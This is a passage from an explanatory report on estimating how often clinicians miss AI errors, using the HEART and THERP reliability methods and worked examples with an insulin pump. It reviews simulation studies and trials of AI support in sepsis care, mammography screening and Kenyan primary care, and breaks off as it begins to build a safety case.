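For example, a nurse might be checking a proposed insulin change that is wrong. The closest task type in the original HEART table is a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention, which has a nominal HEP of 0.09. The nurse is slightly short of time (multiplier 11, proportion 0.1), and the sign of the error is a little hard to pick out from the other readings (multiplier 10, proportion 0.05). The multipliers come from HEART, but the proportions are invented.

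- Time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2
- Weak signal: (10 − 1) × 0.05 + 1 = 1.45
- HEP = 0.09 × 2 × 1.45 = 0.26

On this estimate the nurse would confirm about one wrong proposal in four. Without the time shortage, the HEP falls to 0.13. Other changes move it further:

| Change to the estimate | HEP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| No time shortage | 0.13 |
| Time shortage at proportion 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 0.52 |
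| Check takes place at 03:00 (multiplier 2.4, full effect) | 0.63 |
| Task type: routine, highly practised and rapid (nominal 0.02) | 0.06 |
| Task type: responding to a system with an accurate automated supervisor (nominal 0.00002) | 0.00006 |

The task type in the last row applies only when an automated supervisor interprets the situation accurately. It does not fit a nurse checking an intelligent pump, because the nurse is there in case the pump misinterprets the situation. An analyst could easily count the pump as an automated supervisor, and would then predict that the nurse misses one wrong proposal in 17,000.

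Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against about 25,000 papers and abstracts, of which 180 contained usable error data. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases only because nobody had published anything to contradict them. They revised the other six and added two, distraction (up to ×4) and time of day (×2.4 between the best hour, about 16:00, and the worst, about 03:00). Williams was reviewing his own method, but he and Bell acknowledge that the size of each effect is still an open question. It is fairly safe to assume that time pressure (×11) matters more than boredom (×1.4), but the figure of 11 is much less certain.

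### HEART applied to drug labels

Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues had nurses in Bogotá use HEART to assess old, look-alike drug labels and a redesigned set, which had a white background, different colours for different products and no dangerous abbreviations. The nurses worked in two groups of four, and each group needed about two hours for this one task, mostly to choose the task type and the conditions.

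The nominal human error probability (HEP) was 0.002. The nurses rated the time shortage at 0.9 of its full effect, which multiplied the HEP by ten. The lack of an independent check and the distractions together multiplied it by about ten again. These three conditions bring the HEP to 0.20, not counting any effect of the label.

HEART has no condition called "bad label", so the nurses suggested two that might fit, and the researchers ran the calculation with each.

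| Condition standing for the label | Multiplier | HEP, old label | HEP, new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and user think differently | 8 | 1.33, capped at 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Displays are inconsistent in meaning | 3 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

A probability of 1.33 is impossible. HEART users treat any result above 1 as certain failure, but it actually means the group has applied more conditions than the formula can handle. Even the 0.51 for the better label would mean that about half of all attempts to give a drug on a busy afternoon go wrong.

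The relative result is more believable. The new label cut the HEP by 49% after capping in the first calculation and by 44% in the second. (The paper gives the second reduction as 56%, which is the share of the risk that remains.) Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues cite one experiment in which a redesigned package cut errors by two-thirds. In another, a simulated crisis in an operating room, wrong selections fell from 63% to 40%, a drop of about a third. HEART's estimate of "roughly half" is between these two reductions.

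That agreement may be partly luck. The multiplier for inconsistent displays was 1.2 until Bell and Williams raised it to 3, based on a few studies. With the old multiplier and the same nurses' ratings, the new label would have cut the HEP by only 10%. The nominal value for this type of task has also changed. It was 0.0004 in the original table, which would turn the impossible 1.33 into 0.27. Anyone reporting a HEART estimate should state which version of the tables it uses.

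### THERP's rule for a second failure

The HEART calculation treats the nurse's check as an isolated task. But the check protects the patient only when the pump is wrong, and whatever caused the pump's error may also mislead the nurse. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that this never happens.

THERP's developers met the same problem in nuclear plants, where one operator checks another's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, call it "most unusual" for two such people to fail independently. They recommend measuring how often the second person fails after the first has failed, and offer a rule with five levels of dependence for when nobody has that data. N is the chance that a person acting alone fails at the check. The last two columns are for an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases and a clinician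 who, acting alone, would miss 10% of errors.

| Dependence | Chance of failing after an earlier failure | Clinician misses the AI's error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 0.73% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 23% | 1.1% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 55% | 2.75% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

The choice of dependence level changes the answer tenfold and also changes which remedy works. If training halves the clinician's own miss rate, from 10% to 5%, joint failures also halve under zero dependence. Under high dependence they fall only from 2.75% to 2.6%, because most of the misses come from following the AI.

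There is no formula for picking the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, when they serve the same function, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. If in doubt between two levels, the analyst should take the higher. In one of their examples, a person checking a tax return who adds up a column again in the same order is likely to repeat a mistake (high dependence). Dependence is low if the person adds it in the opposite direction, although they may still misread a 3 that looks like an 8 both times. After 24 hours the arithmetic is effectively independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. Similarly, a nurse who rereads the pump's screen is likely to repeat a mistake. Testing a blood sample from another site is a more independent check, like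 comparing the tax return with the receipts.

How strongly errors on different checks are linked can also depend on whether the person forgets the checks or does them badly. Swain and Guttmann describe pairs of switches that operators treat as a unit, so anyone who forgets one forgets both. Similarly, a nurse who reviews the targets of six pumps in a single round misses all six if she forgets the round, but if she remembers it, she might misread one target and still read the other five correctly.

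The level also depends on the error. In another of their examples, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and miscalibrates three instruments in turn. If the setup error is small, they assume that the technician always accepts the first adjustment and becomes suspicious at the second nine times in ten. If it is large, they assume that the technician becomes suspicious at the first adjustment nine times in ten. A nurse would probably question a proposal to triple the insulin but accept one to raise it by a fifth, so a single level for "the nurse's check" averages over very different mistakes.

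The rule also applies to the opening scene, in which the pump proposed nothing and the nurse kept glancing at a steady trace. Suppose each glance alone has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and the nurse glances ten times. If the glances were independent, the chance of missing the problem all night would be under 3%. With high dependence between each glance and the one before, it is 16%, and with complete dependence it stays at 70%. Complete dependence seems closest to the truth, because the trace looked the same every time and the nurse learned nothing new from it.

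### When multiplying is too hopeful

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to researchers who judged AI models unfit for laboratories because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards in a test. Radpour argues that a mediocre AI can still make people safer by catching hazards they miss. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 20% × 30% = 6%.

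The general argument is sound, but the 6% figure assumes zero dependence. If the researcher looks for hazards after seeing what the AI has flagged, and dependence is high, the researcher's chance of missing a hazard that the AI missed is (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 60%. The pair then misses 30% × 60% = 18% of hazards, barely fewer than the 20% the researcher would miss alone. With complete dependence, the pair misses 30%, which is worse than the researcher working without the AI.

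Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to wrong output, and calls this the most dangerous case, but holds that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. That is plausible if the researcher finishes first and the AI then checks the work without having seen the conclusions, but much less so if the AI's list is on the screen from the start.

The multiplication also assumes that people act on everything the AI catches. The dermatology physicians who answered multiple-choice questions kept a wrong answer in 36% of the cases where the AI had the right one. If researchers ignored good warnings at that rate, another 5% of hazards would get through (20% × 70% × 36%), raising the total from 6% to 11% even with no dependence.

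A study that Radpour cites supports the same conclusion. In it, AI support cut clinicians' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the clinicians had accepted every correction, the AI must have been wrong in 55% of the cases that they got wrong alone. Either the AI shared many of their mistakes or they rejected some of its corrections. The reduction is still large and worthwhile.

Radpour's case is strongest for tired people. A researcher on a night shift who misses half of all hazards would miss 15% with the same AI if the researcher's and the AI's errors were independent, and 22.5% with high dependence. However, tired people may also defer to the AI the most.

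### Comparing the rule with experiments

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that THERP's five equations are a single equation with different weights:

Chance of failing after an earlier failure = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence: 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Rearranging the equation gives the degree of dependence from observed failures:

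a = (observed failure rate − N) ÷ (1 − N)

THERP can therefore be compared with experiments on AI advice. Sánchez reports results for the mammography experiment at three levels of experience. The same review covers an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Unaided, these readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed, compared with 39% when they used the AI. The last row shows the Swedish study of eardrum images. None of these researchers set out to test THERP, and the comparison is only an illustration.

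| Who was reading | Wrong without the AI's error (N) | Wrong with it | High dependence would give | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 58.9% | 45% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 59.4% | 69% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 60.2% | 75% |
| Breast-screening readers, cancers the AI missed | 29% | 61% | 64.5% | 45% |
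| Physicians and students, eardrum images | 59% | 75% | 79.5% | 39% |

The very experienced radiologists are close to high dependence, and the inexperienced ones are well above it. Their rows probably overstate dependence, because N there is the error rate with *correct* advice, and unaided radiologists would presumably have made more mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if the inexperienced group had been wrong half the time unaided, their degree of dependence would be 60% instead of 75%.

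The last two rows don't have this problem, because the same people looked at the same cases with and without the AI. They are weak in other ways, since one study had ten readers and the other had three images with wrong advice. Still, their figures of 45% and 39% are closer to high dependence than to moderate, and nothing in the table supports zero dependence. For an analyst with no local data, high dependence looks like a reasonable starting point when a clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding.

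All of these tasks were difficult, and the results might differ for easy checks. If a nurse misses only one obvious error in 100, an analyst who assumes high dependence would predict that the nurse will miss 50.5% of such errors when the pump makes them. An analyst using HEART might instead treat the pump's influence as another condition, with a multiplier of 4, and predict 4%. For the inexperienced radiologists, whose error rate rose almost exactly fourfold, the multiplier works about as well as high dependence. On an easy task like the nurse's, the two predictions differ more than twelvefold, and none of these experiments can show which is right.

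### Doubts about the numbers

Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that much of the handbook represented their own judgement, and hoped that others would "verify our speculations". They were most confident about applying it to routine work that follows rules, and considered applications to unusual situations highly speculative. A nurse taking over from a pump during an emergency is in an unusual situation, and is also working in a hospital rather than a control room.

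Yang and Park point out that analysts have used the dependence weights unchanged for more than four decades, although the weights had no documented technical basis. They tried to replace the weights using data from student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator. In the eight pairs of actions they list, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, but each figure rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 attempts. Dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, which fits the advice to give the nurse a separate source of information. The analysis is preliminary, and it concerns one person's successive actions, not a person checking a machine.

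The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a newer method called IDHEAS-DEP, in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action, then adjust the performance-influencing factors to match. For the pump, analysts would ask how a wrong proposal affects the nurse. It gives the nurse a number to anchor on, a plausible reason and a button that makes agreeing easy. This is a better question than "moderate or high?", but answering it still requires data on how much each of those things matters.

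Hardly any such data exist for AI advice. None of HEART's conditions describes a machine that is usually right. The nearest is a mismatch between perceived and real risk, which has a multiplier of 4, but nobody has validated it for this purpose. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limits. Newer methods have the same limits. *Integrating Human Barriers in Human Reliability Analysis* adds safety barriers to the calculation for the energy sector, but a small group of experts chose the barriers, and the method needs testing on larger samples.

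Comparisons of estimates with known error rates have had mixed results. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 1997 validation by Kirwan and colleagues of HEART, THERP and a third method. The estimates correlated with the true values, and on average 72% of them fell within a factor of ten. This is accurate enough to distinguish common errors from rare ones. But for the nurse's check, a factor of ten in either direction means that an estimate of 0.26 could correspond to a true value anywhere from about 0.03 to 1.

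The rule also leaves out cases where one failure makes the next less likely. For example, a nurse who has just noticed an obvious pump error may check the pump's next proposal more carefully. Swain and Guttmann knew about this effect but set it aside because they considered it rare in a cooperative control room. It may be more common with AI, since clinicians' trust can drop sharply after a visible error.

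### Using an estimate to rank remedies

Defenders of these methods reply that the estimates are meant for comparisons. Swain and Guttmann thought theirs adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant. Sujan and colleagues see part of HRA's value in healthcare in "requisite imagination", the ability to foresee what might go wrong. A group that has to defend "0.1" for the time shortage will end up discussing the night rota, which may be more useful than the HEP itself.

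The reply is convincing as long as the ranking stays the same when the assumptions change. The hospital choosing between an extra nurse and a laboratory link can check this with the figures it already has. Suppose the extra nurse removes the time shortage, which lowers N from 0.26 to 0.13, and the link lowers dependence to "low" because the nurse no longer relies on the pump's reading. The table shows the share of wrong proposals that nurses would confirm.

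| Present dependence on the pump | No change | Extra nurse | Laboratory link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| High | 63% | 57% | 30% |

The extra nurse is the better choice if dependence is moderate, but the link is much better if dependence is high. The experiments on doctors suggest high dependence, so the link is probably the better choice for now. The group should check that it has not counted the same effect twice. If it included the weak signal in N because the pump makes wrong proposals look convincing, the dependence level already accounts for that.

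These percentages are not suitable for a sales brochure, but they show that the hospital still needs to find out how often its own nurses confirm a wrong proposal, with and without a laboratory result beside it. It can measure this in a simulator before it buys either system.

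## Testing clinicians and AI together before use

A simulator can show how often nurses confirm a wrong insulin proposal, but not whether patients do better with the pump. A hospital or manufacturer therefore needs several tests, usually starting with the cheapest and safest.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Early user studies | Which parts of the design confuse people, while changes are still cheap | How often errors will happen in use |
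| Simulated use with planted failures | Whether clinicians notice and correct the AI's errors | How they will behave after months of correct output |
| Silent run beside normal care | How the AI performs on the unit's own patients and data | How staff respond to it |
| Small supervised introduction | Whether it fits the work, and what workarounds appear | Rare harms; performance without the extra supervision |
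| Comparative trial | Whether patients do better than with usual care | Why, unless the trial also records what clinicians did |

Teams should stage failures in a simulator because nobody may deliberately give a real patient the wrong dose. A team that skips this step won't find out whether nurses catch the pump's errors until real ones occur.

### Early user studies and critical tasks

The international standard for making medical devices usable, IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020), distinguishes formative tests from summative tests. A team runs formative tests during design to find and fix problems, and summative tests to check that the intended users can operate the final design safely. A formative test of the insulin pump might need only six nurses and some drawings of the screen. If two nurses read the "uncertainty marker" as a request and four read it as a notice, the designers know enough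 to change it.

Some early studies assess only what clinicians write. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians plan treatment for difficult cases. Plans scored about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale with AI support than without it. The researchers leave effects on real decisions, workload and patients to later studies, which is reasonable at this stage.

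The US FDA has two guidance documents on human factors. The first, from 2016, covers how to do human factors work, and the second, which took effect on 1 August 2026, covers what to send the regulator. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) defines a critical task as one that could seriously harm the patient or user if done wrongly or not at all. The FDA recommends a table of tasks, possible errors, harms and remedies, much like a SHERPA table but with an added column for the test that will show whether each remedy works. The table has the same weakness as a SHERPA table, because comparing the pump's target with the patient's condition can count as a critical task only if someone has listed it.

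Not every device needs a new summative test. In the FDA's examples, a manufacturer that enlarges the reservoir of an implanted infusion pump can explain in writing why no test is necessary. If it replaces the monochrome screen on the pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen, it has to submit test results. A new autonomous insulin pump would almost certainly need test results too, because it has critical tasks and a complex interface.

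In another, less reassuring example, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions but leaves the screen unchanged. The FDA asks for a short statement and no new human factors data. This avoids a lot of pointless testing, but it assumes that people will use the better algorithm as they used the old one. Researchers have yet to test properly whether nurses check a pump less as it becomes more accurate. If nurses do, a change to the algorithm alone could affect safety. FDA staff have said that the categories determine what a manufacturer submits, not how it should test, so a careful manufacturer can still run human factors tests.

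Hospitals seldom test infusion pumps themselves before buying them. Herrero, Cano and colleagues (2025), in *A review of human factors and infusion pumps*, found only five published studies of human factors testing to support a purchase. They also cite a network of more than 150 American veterans' hospitals in which one of four makes of pump had about five times as many use errors as the others.

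### What 15 users can show

The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group in a summative test. If nurses and doctors do different tasks on the pump, that means 15 of each. The chance that a test reveals a particular error depends on the share of users who would make it (p) and the number of users tested (n):

Chance of seeing the error at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

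| Share of users who make the error | Chance that 15 users show it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | About 3,000 |

By the same formula, if 15 users all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 trials without a failure, or about 470 with one failure. The trials also have to be independent. Twenty nurses doing a task 15 times each don't count as 300 independent trials, because someone who misunderstands the pump will probably misunderstand it every time.

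Testing with fifteen users is enough to find common design flaws, especially if testers ask each person who made an error what they were thinking, but it can't measure rare errors. Suppose a nurse taking over from the pump chooses "pause" instead of "manual" once in 1,000 takeovers, and the patient could die as a result. No affordable usability test would reveal this, but a unit with 150 takeovers a year would see it about once every seven years. The manufacturer therefore has to design the pump so that the error is impossible or harmless. Engineers can then test that safeguard thousands of times without nurses.

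Rare errors by the pump are easier to study, because the team can plant them and measure how often nurses miss them. If the miss rate is high, a fairly small test can detect a remedy that has a large effect. The earlier estimates for high dependence were that nurses confirm 63% of wrong proposals now, and would confirm 30% with the laboratory link and 57% with an extra nurse. A test with about 35 nurses working with the link and 35 without it would have an 80% chance of detecting the link's effect. Detecting the effect of the extra nurse would take more than 1,000 in each group.

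### Twenty nurses and an insulin protocol

In *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management*, Rosen, Romig and colleagues (2021) tested a system similar to the insulin pump at level A2 (human-confirmed execution). It took the patient's glucose readings from the electronic record and calculated the dose under the hospital's protocol. The nurse accepted or changed the dose, then confirmed the rate at the pump. With the manual method, nurses had to find the readings, do the arithmetic and consult two tables.

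Twenty critical care nurses each completed 12 simulated scenarios, six with each method, switching after every three. A coin toss decided which method came first.

| Measure | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong infusion rates | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Average time per scenario | 83 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Average workload rating (apparently out of 21) | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 52 | 87 |

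Nurses trusted the two methods about equally after three scenarios with each. After six, they trusted the automated one significantly more.

The manual error rate of 17% is alarming because the nurses were in a quiet room and knew that someone was measuring their performance. In eight of the 20 errors, the nurse changed the infusion rate in the wrong direction or stopped the infusion unnecessarily. Rosen and colleagues think such errors would very likely have altered a patient's glucose significantly. On the ward, a second nurse would have checked the dose, but the study did not include this check.

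Automation clearly removed calculation errors, although zero errors in 120 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%, even if every trial was independent. The study does not show whether nurses would catch a wrong recommendation, because it reports no planted errors. It counted an error only when the confirmed rate differed from the protocol's, so a nurse who pressed "confirm" every time without reading the screen would have had a perfect score. The care of the septic patient in the opening scene would also have been scored as perfect if the protocol had the same ordinary target range.

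The scenarios included no dangerously low or high glucose and nothing that required leaving the protocol, so no nurse had to take over. The study also never tested what happens when the system has the wrong data, so Rosen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the result could make the second nurse's check unnecessary. They acknowledge that they cannot say the system is safer than the manual method with a double check, and they call for more realistic studies. Some nurses worried about losing skills and awareness of their patients' condition.

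### Sepsis doctors and unsafe advice

Researchers at Imperial College London have deliberately introduced dangerous advice into a simulated intensive care unit. They study the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It learned from the records of 17,083 patients (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards for such a system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.

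*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a later simulation in which 38 intensive care doctors worked with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients, chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise the doses. The doctor also said whether to stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which gave extreme doses of one or both treatments.

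Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts cases where doctors did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. Such a request does not show that the doctor had noticed a danger, because doctors also asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice. The 29% excludes these requests, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

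Stopping 29% of safe advice would be a serious problem. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, about 35 of every 36 stops would block safe advice. Some of those stops may have been reasonable, since nobody knows the best doses in sepsis and the doctors' own prescriptions varied widely.

The 83% may be higher than a hospital could expect. The doses were extreme, which the researchers accept could have made them easier to reject. Doctors saw one patient at a time with no time limit, and knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively. They also had to say whether they would stop each recommendation. Nobody asks a nurse this while an autonomous pump is running, so the study tested the doctors' judgement more than their vigilance. On the other hand, the doctors could not watch how the patient responded, as they could on a ward.

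*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) also found, in an experiment using written cases, that intensive care doctors can filter out poor sepsis advice. Doctors who saw simple recommendations made the best choice in 56% of difficult decisions, compared with 32% if they had always followed the advice.

The Imperial simulation also tested the influence of a colleague. In one of each doctor's unsafe scenarios, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous recommendation to accepting it. Two is too few for a reliable rate, but most experiments on AI advice don't include a colleague. Junior doctors also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that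 gives them such a tool at night needs a senior doctor available to provide one.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The explanations beside it averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study had too few doctors to tell whether that difference was real. Doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

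The doctors probably recognised the extreme doses from their own knowledge, without needing the AI's reasons. But gaze is an imperfect guide to thought, and doctors who had just studied the chart may not have needed to look again. The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not match how much they had looked at it, so a manufacturer needs more than a satisfaction survey to show that explanations protect patients.

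### Silent runs and supervised introductions

In a silent run, the pump would read a real patient's glucose and record what it would have done, while a nurse controlled the insulin as usual without seeing the pump's proposals. The unit might find that a sepsis diagnosis reaches the pump four hours late, or that the sensor loses its signal whenever a patient goes for a scan. The unit could also count the calls the pump would have made at night and compare them with the staff on duty.

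But good performance on data is not enough. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes when a hospital used it.

Silent runs also can't test how a device that acts would perform over a whole night in control, only each of its proposals separately. Suppose the pump would have given four millilitres an hour and the nurse gives two. The next glucose reading shows the effect of the nurse's dose, so the pump's next proposal responds to that dose instead of its own. The run may also be too short to include important errors. A pump that errs on one patient-day in 500 has about a one-in-seven chance of making no errors in 1,000 patient-days.

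The next step could be a trial on two beds during day shifts, with tighter dose limits than usual and an extra nurse who has no other duties. At first, the pump might only prepare changes for a nurse to confirm. Observers would measure how long staff take to answer the pump's calls and look for workarounds, such as a colleague entering a minimal order to get the pump started. The team should decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as a dose outside the authorised limits or a set number of unanswered calls.

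The extra nurse makes this step safer, but the results will look better than they would in normal use. The unit should withdraw the extra support gradually and keep measuring. Reliance can develop quickly, as it did within a week among the drivers of autonomous cars, so the first few days may not be typical.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A comparative trial measures how well clinicians and AI perform together, including any errors that people make because of the AI. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women mentioned earlier, AI support raised cancer detection with far fewer readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 16 radiologists worked with the AI.

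The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished reading and turned them on. The risk score was visible from the start. The researchers wanted it to make radiologists less likely to miss cancers in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones.

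The radiologists were instructed to recall every woman in the highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, overruling the AI in about 400 cases. False-positive rates were almost the same with AI support (1.5%) and without it (1.4%).

The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers that appear after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that the rate with AI support was not more than 20% worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer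 cases", citing 82 with AI support and 93 without it. Those counts are accurate, but the confidence interval also allows for an increase of up to 18% in the rate.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This is firmer evidence of benefit. However, most of the rise comes from 76 extra cancers found at screening, a few of which might never have caused harm.

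MASAI mainly measured outcomes, such as the number of readings and recalls. Its main results do not show how often a radiologist missed a cancer because the AI had given it a low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers the eye-tracking study mentioned earlier, in which an AI's misses led readers to overlook cancers they would otherwise have found. MASAI's results suggest that the benefits outweighed such errors overall, which is what matters most to a screening programme. A hospital with different software or less experienced radiologists would still want to know how common these errors were.

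The effect may also have grown as the radiologists got used to the AI. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the AI and perhaps trusted it more, though chance could explain some of the difference.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, examined the radiologists' responses more directly. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's first results raised concerns that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it wrongly flagged an image and too rarely when it was right. A later analysis compared outcomes for women flagged by the AI, by radiologists or by both. Other trials could make the same comparison if they record the AI's and the clinician's judgements separately.

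### A generative AI aid in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that measured both outcomes and part of the human response. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician filled it in. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, describes its signals as green for no action, yellow for advice and red for something the clinician needs to review.

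Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the result was also consistent with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the AI.

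A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they did not fully follow good advice in at least 723 cases. The panel considered their decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been a much bigger problem than automation bias, and it may help explain why better advice did not clearly improve patients' outcomes.

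The figures do not show why clinicians held back. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool did not slow clinicians much, but consultation time is a crude measure of workload. The trial also could not rule out rare harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of its 33 serious adverse events to the AI, but Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as the trial included.

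### A checklist for judging a test

Someone who has to judge a simulation of the insulin pump can start with four questions.

| Question | A convincing test | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Was the workload realistic? | The nurse also manages a ventilator, a falling blood pressure and the usual alarms | One task in a quiet room with no time limit |
| Did the testers plant errors at a believable rate? | One or two in several hours of correct output, including one where the pump stays silent | No errors, or errors in a third or half of cases |
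| Were these the right users? | Bedside nurses from several units, including night and temporary staff | Only enthusiasts, senior staff or people who helped design the pump |
| Did anyone have to take over? | The pump calls while the nurse is busy elsewhere; testers time the response and check the new rate and the return to automatic mode | The nurse is already standing at the pump |

Handover seems to be the least tested part of clinicians' work with AI. None of the insulin, sepsis, mammography and Kenyan studies required a clinician to take over from an AI that had been acting alone.

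Planting errors at a believable rate takes a lot of testing time, because nurses spend most of each session on correct output. A reasonable compromise is to plant one error late in each nurse's session, before the nurse has any reason to be suspicious. With 20 nurses, that gives only 20 results. If ten miss the error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. This range is wide, but it is enough to reject a manufacturer's claim that nurses will catch nine errors in ten.

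## Building the safety case and meeting the rules

A safety case sets out a manufacturer's claims about the safety of its product, with the evidence for and against each, so that people who did not run the tests can judge whether the product is safe enough to use. For example, if a manufacturer claims that nurses will catch nine in ten of its pump's errors, a simulation in which half of the nurses miss an error is evidence against that claim.

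A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Its context specifies the patients, staff and software version for which it should hold. Evidence comes from tests, analysis or observation, and the argument, which authors often leave out, explains why that evidence supports the claim. For example, a test in which 15 nurses all operate a pump correctly supports a claim that its screen has no very common design flaw, but not a claim that errors are rare.

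Counter-evidence can contradict the claim or undermine the support for it. If observers see a night nurse confirm a wrong dose, that contradicts the claim. If every nurse in the simulation had helped to design the pump, the claim may still be true, but the team has lost its reason for believing it.

Sound evidence can also mislead if the context is wrong. Preston and colleagues cite a study in which an AI classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians when the images resembled its training data, but did significantly worse on other images. The pump's context has to cover staff as well as patients, because a test in which each nurse has one patient is weak evidence for a unit where each nurse has three.

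### A compact safety case for the pump

All the numbers in this example are invented. The top claim is that insulin care with the pump is acceptably safe for adult patients on one intensive care unit. The context is a unit with 16 beds, electronic prescribing, no more than two patients per nurse and one named version of the software. The pump changes the insulin rate within limits by itself, but a nurse must confirm any new dosing scale. "Acceptably safe" means no more than one serious uncorrected dosing error in 1,000 patient-days. The hospital would have to justify that figure, for instance by comparing it with manual care.

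Five human factors claims support the top claim, alongside technical claims about the sensor, the algorithm and the dose limits.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
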